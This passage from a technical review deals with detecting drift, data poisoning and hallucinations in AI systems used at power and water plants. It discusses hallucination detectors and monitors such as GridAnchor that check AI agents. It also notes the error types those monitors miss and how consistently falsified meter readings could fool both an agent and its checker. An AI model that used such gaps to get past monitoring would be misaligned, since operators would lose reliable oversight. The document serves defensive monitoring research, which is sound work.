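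The guarantee holds only if the new bearing comes from the same conditions as the other 99, so conformal prediction can also be used to detect drift. Once the utility knows the new bearing's true life, it can rank the model's error on that bearing among the other 99 errors. A conformal p-value is roughly the share of errors that are at least as large. If only three of the 99 earlier errors are larger, the p-value lies between 0.03 and 0.04. While conditions stay the same, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but if the model gets worse, small p-values become more common.

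A conformal martingale is a bet on this. In *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a bet on small p-values multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.03 increases the money by 47 percent, and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40 percent. The alarm limit works as in the previous game.

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm at any change, including a harmless one. WATCH reduces alarms about harmless changes by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed.

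WATCH detected a changed relation after 116, 190 and 173 observations on three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1 percent. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803 observations. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's advantage over them is that it avoids unnecessary alarms.

Both methods still need outcomes. An ordinary conformal martingale also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter when nothing is wrong. Hourly readings from one pump violate this assumption because each resembles the one before. Prinster and colleagues added a condition about order to their theory after finding a counterexample to the original version, though they report that their experiments are unaffected.

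### Which detector works best

No detector in the recent comparisons is best at everything. *What Changed?* tested seven detectors on artificial datasets in which the inputs changed, the relation between the inputs and the target changed, or nothing changed. SEA is one of the datasets in which that relation changed.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected, in observations |
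|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3, which uses inputs only | 0% | All changed relations | 1,000 |
| WATCH, rebuilt for this test | 20% | 60% on SEA | 34–5,506 |
| The paper's own method | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The seventh, a variant of DDM called EDDM, raised a false alarm in every run. The paper's own method trains one classifier to tell old data from new using only the inputs, and another using both inputs and outcomes. If the second classifier does better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The method's perfect score comes from only 40 runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent.

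Knowing the type of change saved work in that test. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, including INSECTS, a collection of real sensor readings. Gradual drift was generally the hardest to find. ADWIN ranked highest for finding changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but responded slowly.

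The two comparisons therefore disagree about DDM. They used different models, which greatly affects DDM's results, and they count false alarms differently. Iovine and colleagues report the share of alarms that are false, ignoring repeats, so a detector that rarely raises an alarm can do well. They also left every detector at its default settings. A utility that expects slow wear would learn more than either ranking can show by adding an artificial slow fault to its own archived data and replaying it.

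### A digital twin with late and missing data

A detector may also receive late or incomplete data, because industrial networks delay and lose messages. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) studied whether a detector based on a digital twin can still find attacks with such data. The twin is a neural network trained on normal operation that predicts sensor readings up to ten time steps ahead. The system measures how the twin's prediction errors grow and persist, and a CUSUM chart adds up the unusual ones. In the tests with degraded data, the twin received its data ten steps late and with gaps.

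| Dataset | Twin's data | Attacks detected | Average delay, in time steps | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | Clean | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% |
| | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% |
| HAI, industrial control | Clean | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% |
| | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL, simulated water network | Clean | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% |
| | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% |

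Detection did not get worse with degraded data, and on two datasets it improved. The researchers suggest that the degradation can make the effects of an attack more visible.

The false alarm rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the detector may have caught attacks by chance. After each alarm starts, the system holds it for 10 steps and then blocks new alarms for 50, so it can start an alarm on at most 1 in 60 steps, or 1.67 percent. The false alarm rate in all three degraded tests was almost exactly that. If the rate counts alarm starts per time step, as the paper's definition suggests, the detector was raising alarms about as often as it could during normal operation. It would then catch almost any attack longer than 60 steps by chance, after about 30 steps on average. The clean results on HAI, with a much lower false alarm rate, are better evidence that the method works.

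Kampourakis and colleagues do not show how to tell an attack from delayed or missing data. They state that their system doesn't try to classify the cause, and they rely on attacks lasting longer than ordinary disturbances. A network fault that lasts for hours could therefore look like an attack.

### Can any detector tell poisoning from honest drift?

In the worst case, a detector that has only the stored data cannot tell whether the data has been altered. Suppose the archive lists a pump's outlet pressure as 5 bar throughout. The gauge may have read 5, or it may have read 6 and an attacker subtracted 1 from every record. Both cases produce the same archive, so any program that reads only the archive must return the same result for both.

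*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a general version of this for plants whose behaviour is known only from stored data. If an attacker can alter even one sensor's data, some poisoned dataset exactly matches an honest dataset from a slightly different plant. Adding sensors does not remove the problem, nor does knowing how many sensors the attacker could have altered.

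The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the plant, so an attack by someone who knows less may still be detectable. Shinohara and colleagues also identify information that would help with detection, such as a long stretch of data known to be clean or a known relation between the sensors and the process. Their controller starts with records from protected storage, then uses trustworthy live measurements to reconstruct the rest.

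An attacker may not need to falsify any readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies radio networks in which an attacker creates real traffic and the network reports it accurately. Below a certain threshold, clean and poisoned measurements are identical, so no amount of training data can help a detector separate them. The paper cites an earlier detector that found between 62 and 99 percent of forged values, depending on how much the attacker exaggerated them. Similarly, someone who secretly opened a valve in a water plant would produce accurate readings.

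Attackers can also target the process of adapting to drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most drift detectors assume changes are unrelated to the deployed model, but an attacker chooses changes for their effect on it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned data that slows, exaggerates or misdirects a model's adaptation to a real change. For example, when the utility switches to shorter-lived bearings, an attacker could add records with the old lifetimes to hide the difference. The paper considers such attacks especially dangerous when few outcomes are available, because false records can use up the few checks the operator can make.

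Independent physical knowledge can sometimes narrow down the cause. *BALLAST* compares the sensors with both a digital twin and a mass balance, which checks that the water entering a tank equals the water leaving it plus the water that stays. If the twin matches the sensors but the mass balance fails, the system reports that someone has manipulated the sensors and that the twin has learned the false pattern. If the twin and sensors differ but the mass balance holds, it reports that the twin is wrong. A miscalibrated flow meter could trigger the first rule without any attacker and, according to the paper, an attacker who falsifies readings and command logs consistently can avoid triggering either rule.

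### Auditing a random sample

A simple alternative to a drift detector is to check a random sample of outputs against the truth. An engineer could compare a maintenance assistant's values with the manufacturer's manual. A crew could check the bearing model by opening randomly chosen pumps and inspecting the bearings. This kind of audit doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, so it can catch errors caused by hallucination, poisoning or a new make of bearing.

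The difficulty is the number of checks. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ in two periods at the 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each period needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Checks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
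| 10% | 20% | 200 |

At five minutes per value, 2,300 checks would take an engineer about 190 hours. For bearings, at 20 outcomes a year, collecting that many outcomes would take 115 years. The gambler needed only about 850 checks to detect the same rise because the gambler was assumed to know the starting rate exactly and stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. If an auditor using the formula above also stopped early, false alarms would accumulate.

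The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the assistant's values come in groups of five that are either all right or all wrong, checking all five gives no more evidence than checking one. An engineer who checks whole groups would then need 11,500 values instead of 2,300. Checking only one value from each group keeps the number at 2,300.

A second model can reduce the number of outputs that need to be checked against true outcomes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a second model judge many outputs and use a few true outcomes to correct its bias. Suppose the second model judges 3 percent of all outputs to be wrong. On a small checked sample, it judges 2 percent to be wrong when 4 percent really are, so its estimate there is 2 percentage points too low. Adding that difference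 gives a corrected estimate of 3 + (4 − 2), or 5 percent.

In an image test with one checked and 15 unchecked outputs per step, this method raised an alarm about 160 steps after errors passed the limit. A method that used only the checked outputs took about 200 steps, and one that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm during the test. The improvement is useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which is high for a plant.

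The utility could also choose which outputs to check. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that selects the outputs whose checks would most reduce uncertainty in the accuracy estimate. Each check should then be more informative if the drift is gradual, but the method may miss errors the model makes with high confidence, so some checks should remain random.

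Even a large audit can miss a narrow fault. If an attacker has targeted one of 200 pumps, a random sample of 20 has only a 10 percent chance of including it. The utility can improve the odds by always including its most critical pumps. It can report their results separately so that they don't distort the average.

### Fixed test sets

Many developers rerun the same set of questions at regular intervals because they only have to establish the right answers once. If the utility asks its maintenance assistant the same 500 questions every month, a sudden fall in the score can reveal a faulty software update, a changed prompt or a damaged document index.

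Repeating the same test cannot reveal a change in the plant, because an unchanged bearing model will get the same score every month, whatever is happening to the bearings. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* illustrates this with a model whose assumed accuracy stayed at its original test value while its true accuracy fell.

A fixed set also misses faults that its questions don't cover. If one of 10,000 values in the document store is false, 500 randomly chosen questions, each about a different value, have a 5 percent chance of including it. Repeating the same questions every month does not improve that chance. Choosing 500 at random from the full range of values each month would raise it to about 46 percent over a year.

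A test with outdated answers can even lower a correct model's score. After the utility changes its make of bearing, a model that has learned the new lifetimes will score worse on a test based on the old bearings' lifetimes. An engineer who trusted the score might restore the previous version, which is wrong about the new bearings.

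## Checking AI outputs against repeated answers, sources and physics

Drift detectors and audits estimate how often a model is wrong across many outputs, but a technician about to tighten the bolts on pump 12 needs to know whether one answer is right. Software can check a single answer by querying the model again to see whether the answer changes, comparing it with a source document, or testing it against the physics of the plant.

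### Asking the same question again

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. If the maintenance assistant answers 60 N·m, then 80, then 70 to the same question, at least two of the answers are wrong. Self-consistency checks look for this disagreement. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several more responses and tests whether they support or contradict the first. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of such methods.

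Comparing the wording alone would cause false alarms, because "60 N·m" and "about 44 pound-feet" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. They ask the question ten times with some randomness, and a language model judges whether each answer implies the other. If both do, the answers go into the same group. In the simplest version, the score is

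entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For the bolts on pump 12, where the manual gives 60 N·m:

| Ten answers from the assistant | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 60 | 0 |
| Six say 60, three say 80, one says 70 | 1.30 bits |
| All ten differ | 3.32 bits |
| All say 80 | 0 |

The system flags an answer if the entropy is above a threshold. It would probably catch the second and third cases, but it cannot distinguish the last case from the first.

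The grouping can also go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the entropy scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.790 could catch about 31 percent of wrong answers while flagging 5 percent of right ones. In a set of 1,000 values with 20 errors, it would catch about 6 errors and flag 49 correct values.

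Newer results are mostly less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four recent open models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the model and task. On answers based on retrieved documents, the task closest to a maintenance assistant's, it scored 0.51 to 0.61. A score that takes much less computation, based only on the probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer, reached 0.62 to 0.74. Li and colleagues used five repeated answers instead of ten, which may explain part of the drop.

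How well semantic entropy works also depends on the subject. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it scored 0.884 for trivia but 0.688 for medical questions on Llama 3.2 3B. Questions about industrial plants are also specialised, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that counting shared words worked about as well as semantic entropy on two small models of the kind that run on local devices. But the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, too few to compare the methods precisely.

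### Why a repeated error passes

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that one model gave ten identical answers for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

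Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on both kinds of error. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors were almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected errors on which the model's answers agreed. More surprisingly, other methods also did worse on these errors. A classifier that uses the model's internal state, trained and tested on the same kind of questions, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors but 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones.

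The training that turns a raw model into an assistant can make its answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked an assistant model 790 questions ten times each. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. At a high temperature of 1.5, which makes answers more random, the share was still 38 percent. The share varies greatly between models. On a smaller set of questions, it was 28.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 1 percent for Mistral-7B, so a plant would have to measure it for the model it uses.

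Long answers cause a further problem because a model builds on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with those directly after it. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. These tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. If the same holds for a maintenance procedure written for the wrong pump, the check is more likely to catch the first wrong value than those that follow from it.

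A planted document also produces repeated errors. If the assistant retrieves a false page that gives 80 N·m, it can repeat that figure every time, and the answers agree because they all come from the same page.

### Checking each claim against a document

A document check can catch an error that the model repeats, because it doesn't depend on the model changing its answer. The software splits the answer into separate claims, finds a passage about each in the source documents, and tests whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Suppose the assistant writes "tighten the bolts to 80 N·m and regrease every 2,000 hours". If the manual gives 60 N·m and 2,000 hours, the check rejects the first claim and accepts the second.

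Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field, conclude that checks of this kind deal effectively with factual errors but are extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge. The reason is easy to see if the page itself may be false:

| | The answer matches the page | The answer differs from the page |
|---|---|---|
| The page is right | A right answer passes | The check flags a wrong answer |
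| The page is false | A wrong answer passes | The check may flag a right answer |

In the bottom row, the check misses the error and also does harm. If the assistant learned the correct torque in training and answers 60, a planted page listing 80 makes that answer look like a hallucination. A system that automatically rewrites flagged answers would then replace 60 with 80.

Bad advice can also cite an accurate page. In the forced mappings that Gil de Avalle and colleagues found, the step was real but didn't fit the symptom. To catch these, the check would have to compare the conditions for the step with what the operator reported.

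A claim missing from the documents may still be true. A plant with incomplete manuals must either flag many correct statements or let unsupported ones through.

### What theory says about automatic detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. They describe a game with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it. One of these worlds is real, and the detector receives true statements from it one at a time. The detector can also check what the language model is able to output. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it always judges correctly whether any of the model's outputs are false.

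The researchers prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out which world is the real one. The mathematician Dana Angluin found the condition for solving that much older problem in 1980. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) explains that each world needs a finite set of true statements that works as a fingerprint. Many collections of worlds fail this condition, including some that computer scientists consider simple.

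For example, suppose that valid part numbers either include every whole number or stop at some unknown limit. A language model that can output any whole number hallucinates only if there is a limit. A detector given examples of valid numbers up to 5,000 can't determine whether 5,001 is valid. Concluding that there is no limit could be wrong, and adding examples up to 6,000 would leave the same uncertainty about 6,001.

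One labelled false example solves this. If an engineer tells the detector that 5,001 is not a valid part number, and the model can output 5,001, the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible in their game if the detector eventually receives every statement labelled true or false.

Detection may still be possible in a plant, because the negative result depends on there being infinitely many possible worlds and on judging everything the model could output. A utility has a finite number of pumps and may need to check only one torque. The positive result is equally far from practice, since it gives no limit on how many labels the detector needs. It also assumes that the labels are correct, and the paper leaves wrong labels for future work. Still, the results suggest that a plant should keep the false answers its staff find, with corrections, instead of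 deleting them.

### GridAnchor: false claims in a simulated grid

Many AI outputs in a plant are numbers that no document contains, such as tomorrow's demand or the voltage at an unmetered point. Physics can limit the values these numbers take. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) uses such limits to check the outputs of AI agents that run a simulated rural power grid.

The grid has 97 buses at 20 kilovolts, batteries, and up to 45.7 megawatts (MW) of renewable generation that a controller can curtail (turn down). Voltages should stay within 5 percent of their nominal value. Without control, the voltage of at least one bus is outside this range in 31 percent of the year's 15-minute steps.

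Three agents work in a chain. A forecaster predicts the demand and available renewable power at each bus. An estimator uses the forecasts and meter readings to calculate the voltages. A dispatcher, a very small language model, then decides how much to charge the batteries and how much generation to curtail. It also outputs the highest predicted voltage and the total power curtailed. No agent gives the uncertainty of its numbers, and the next agent uses them as if they were measurements.

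Bahi and Masrur define a cyber-physical hallucination as a claim that differs from the real physical value by more than a set tolerance. For voltage, the tolerance is 1 percent of the nominal value. An action also counts if:

- it breaks a device limit
- it leaves a voltage outside the permitted band when an expert controller could have avoided this
- it contradicts what the dispatcher said about it
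- other software cannot read it

This is wider than the usual meaning of hallucination, because it includes numerical errors by models that write no text.

The researchers injected eight types of error, including a value drawn at random from the training data, a wrong unit or scale, a reversed sign, an old message sent again, two locations with their values swapped, a slow ramp, and a stated reason that doesn't match the action.

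### From residuals to calibrated alarms

GridAnchor calculates what the agents' claims imply and compares the results with each other and with the meters. One of its residuals checks the power balance:

residual = power measured at the substation − (net demand implied by the forecasts + estimated losses)

If the forecasts imply 6.0 MW and losses are 0.1 MW, but the substation supplies 6.4 MW, the residual is 0.3 MW. Other residuals are the differences between the estimator's voltages and those the forecasts imply, and between the dispatcher's expected voltage and a simplified grid model's prediction. A neural network trained on artificial errors turns the residuals into a score for each claim.

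GridAnchor sets its alarm limits using conformal p-values like those in WATCH, based on the scores of correct claims of the same kind. Each 15-minute step has about 300 claims, so flagging every p-value below 0.05 would cause about 15 false alarms per step. GridAnchor therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter limit when few claims look suspicious. With a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, a single suspicious claim is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.1/300, or about 0.0003.

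When the researchers had injected no error, the p-values gave false-alarm rates for individual claims close to their targets, at 1.17, 5.07 and 9.96 percent for targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent. But when another claim in the same step was false, the rate at the 5 percent target rose to 16.74 percent, because one false number disturbs the residuals of its neighbours. In steps where the full procedure flagged anything, an average of 85 percent of the flagged claims were actually correct. An operator could therefore treat an alarm as a sign that something is wrong, but not as a reliable guide to which number to change.

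### How well GridAnchor detected errors

The main score, AUPRC, combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random would score about 0.04 here because only 3.7 percent of the messages contained errors. The table compares GridAnchor with some alternatives. The self-consistency check recalculates each forecast and estimate with five separately trained models and queries the dispatcher five times.

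| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency with tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |

The autoencoder was the best of the six baselines. GridAnchor scored higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −0.014 to 0.032, includes zero, so the result does not establish which is better.

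GridAnchor also had an advantage because it had learned from its training labels how large an error had to be to count. The baselines had not, so they flagged changes that were real but within the tolerance. With the same tolerances, the self-consistency check scored 0.874, and the interval for its difference from GridAnchor also includes zero.

The columns for each agent are more informative than the overall ranking. Physics checks helped most with voltages and dispatch actions, which the grid's equations constrain closely. Recalculation worked better for forecasts.

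### Errors that mostly went undetected

GridAnchor did badly when an agent resent an old message, scoring 0.224 when measured against messages from steps with no injected error. The values in an old message were consistent with each other when the agent first sent it, so they still look plausible together an hour or a day later. The self-consistency check scored above 0.93 on every type of error, including this one, because it recalculated the values from current data.

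Forecast errors at a single bus were also hard to find. Without any injection, the forecaster made such errors in 0.46 percent of its demand claims, and GridAnchor flagged only 26.9 percent of them. A rough calculation shows that these errors are too small to show up reliably in the substation meter's readings. Peak demand is 10.6 MW across 96 loads, or about 0.11 MW each on average. A 10 percent error in one load is about 0.011 MW, which is about a fifth of the meter's own error of about 0.5 percent, or 0.053 MW at peak.

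The main scores leave out messages whose only errors are natural ones like these. When Bahi and Masrur included them, GridAnchor's score fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's from 0.837 to 0.489. The lower scores probably better reflect performance in service, where nobody injects the errors.

Slow ramps need separate treatment because many never became large enough to count as false. With false alarms held at 1 percent, GridAnchor flagged 1.6 percent of affected messages when the ramp was half the claim's normal error and 27.0 percent when it was eight times the normal error. The best of the three strongest baselines flagged 29.5 and 100 percent, respectively. But even the largest ramps pushed a claim past its tolerance in only 26.9 percent of messages, and GridAnchor was trained to ignore the rest.

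That may be reasonable for a single 15-minute step, but it's a poor way to find silent degradation, because the aim is to catch a ramp while it is still small. Detection also depended heavily on training. In one run, the score for ramps fell from 0.902 to 0.237 when the researchers left ramps out of the training data. Even with ramps included, the score ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 across random seeds.

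### When the messages control the grid

In a second set of tests, the agents' decisions changed the simulated grid. When GridAnchor flagged a claim, it replaced false inputs, queried the later agents again, and adjusted the dispatcher's action if the action still looked unsafe.

| Protection | Voltages outside the band | Wrong actions carried out per run | Energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
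| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Digital twin with the same corrections | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Safety filter on every action | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

The digital twin did nearly as well as GridAnchor despite its much lower detection score. A detector that misses many false forecasts can still keep the grid safe if few of the ones it misses matter.

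Of 257 errors injected into the forecaster and estimator, only 3 led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher. In the worst case, a wrong unit or scale in the dispatcher's message raised the voltage to 6.7 percent above nominal, compared with 4.3 percent for the same step with GridAnchor.

This suggests checking the final action first. The safety filter, which checks only the final action, prevented every violation but curtailed about two thirds more energy than the expert controller. It also can't identify which agent failed, whereas GridAnchor identified the right one in 82.2 percent of steps with an injected error.

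These results all come from one simulation study, with 16 test days for the control experiments and no data from a working grid. The researchers used the same plant model to simulate the grid and to decide which claims were false. The dispatcher has 0.83 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than an ordinary language model, and a larger model might fail in other ways. GridAnchor scored lower on a second simulated grid, at 0.719 without retraining and 0.788 with it.

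### Which check catches which fault

| Fault | Repeated answers | Document check | Physics check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value that changes each time | Often | Yes, if the store has the right page | Only if it conflicts with a measurement |
| Wrong value that the model repeats | No | Yes, if the store has the right page | Only if it conflicts with a measurement |
| False page in the document store | No | No | Only if it conflicts with a measurement |
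| Real step in the wrong place | Only if the step changes | Rarely | Only if it conflicts with a measurement |
| Wrong unit in a dispatch message | Sometimes | No document to compare | Usually |
| Old message sent again | Yes, if recalculated from current data | No document to compare | Rarely |
| Meter readings falsified consistently | No | No | No |

Physics checks can be narrow. They can't test the 80 N·m torque for pump 12 because no sensor measures how tight the bolts are, so no reading would conflict with that value until a bolt failed. For that value, the utility depends on the manual being right.

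### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Two checks help less if they fail on the same cases. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors and a second model reviews its answers. If the reviewer independently misses one error in ten, about 2 get through. If 10 of the errors come from false information that both models learned, the reviewer misses all 10 of those and about 1 of the rest, so about 11 get through.

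Different language models may share relatively few mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Adding evidence from a second model also improved detection. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the detection score from 0.825 to 0.879. The results favour a larger second model from a different family. However, the tests used public trivia and science questions, and models may agree more often on plant questions if they learned from the same few manuals.

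The self-consistency check in the GridAnchor study used five models trained on the same data as the forecaster. It scored 0.986 on forecasts with injected errors, because none of the five models had the injected value. It flagged only 19.4 percent of the forecaster's natural errors in demand, because the five models tended to make those errors too. A test with injected errors can therefore make a checker look much more independent of the model it checks than it is.

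Shared inputs have the same effect even when the models have nothing else in common. Two assistants from different companies will both answer 80 N·m if they read the same planted page. GridAnchor uses the same meter readings as the estimator it checks, so an attacker who falsifies them consistently, as in the attack by Liu, Ning and Reiter, could mislead both.

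## What operators notice and what the incident record shows

A person can be a more independent check than a second model. A technician who feels pump 12 shaking has evidence that doesn't come from the meters or the document store. But that evidence helps only if the technician trusts it over a screen that shows 80 weeks of remaining life.

### Why people follow wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It causes errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, as when a technician tightens the bolts to 80 N·m because the assistant gave that figure. It also causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a planner ignores a noisy pump because the dashboard is green. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*,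 a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that reviewers treat a system's silence as evidence even when it only reflects what the system cannot detect.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

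| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design resembles silent degradation because people came to trust the system before it began to make mistakes. But the AI was simulated, and its errors were frequent and began suddenly, so the figures are a poor guide to how many errors people would miss in practice.

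Other experiments found a weaker effect. People could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still followed bad advice more than half the time. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed a decision aid's choice of manoeuvre on 75.3 percent of trials when it was right and 56.6 percent when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers to hard questions adopted its suggestion 77.0 percent of the time when it was right and 61.0 percent when it was wrong.

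Extra work also makes people less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An operator has to find the manual to check the torque for pump 12, and stop the pump to check the bearing.

A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people are less able to detect the failures of highly accurate automation. Training people about the bias and prompting them to verify have done little to reduce it. Some people made errors even after opening the information that showed the advice was wrong.

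But much of this evidence may overstate the problem for skilled staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Of seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own field, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

### Factory workers who rejected good advice

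Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland wrongly rejected more AI predictions than they wrongly accepted, mainly because few of the predictions were wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI model scored each board from 0 to 100, with a low score suggesting a defect. Some workers saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area.

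| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy, averaged over good and defective boards | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five boards. On average, a worker who saw just the score therefore rejected about 13 correct predictions and accepted less than one wrong prediction. This explains how the workers could catch most of the AI's errors and still do worse than the AI alone. Because the AI made so few errors, the 86.4 and 96.9 percent figures rest on very few boards.

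The workers could check the AI by looking at the board, because a missing component is visible in the image. A planner cannot check an estimate of 80 weeks this way. Heatmaps don't always help people catch errors. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, those with heatmaps overruled 50.8 percent of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent for those without.

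Language models can also reject good advice. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) had them make the final diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant with help from a specialised but imperfect tool. Their most common error was failing to use the tool's correct diagnosis. An explicit instruction on how to choose between the tool's diagnosis and their own made them accept fewer wrong diagnoses but miss more correct ones.

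### Alarm fatigue and false displays in control rooms

People who receive too many alarms, especially false ones, may stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. In the earlier example where only 9 percent of alarms were real, an operator who ignored most of them would usually be right. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, warns that floods of alarms, false positives and unclear messages can make an alarm system ineffective. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) links the burden of alerts to burnout and to intruders going undetected for longer.

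Better detection alone may not help much. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and found that many struggled to work out what had caused an alarm.

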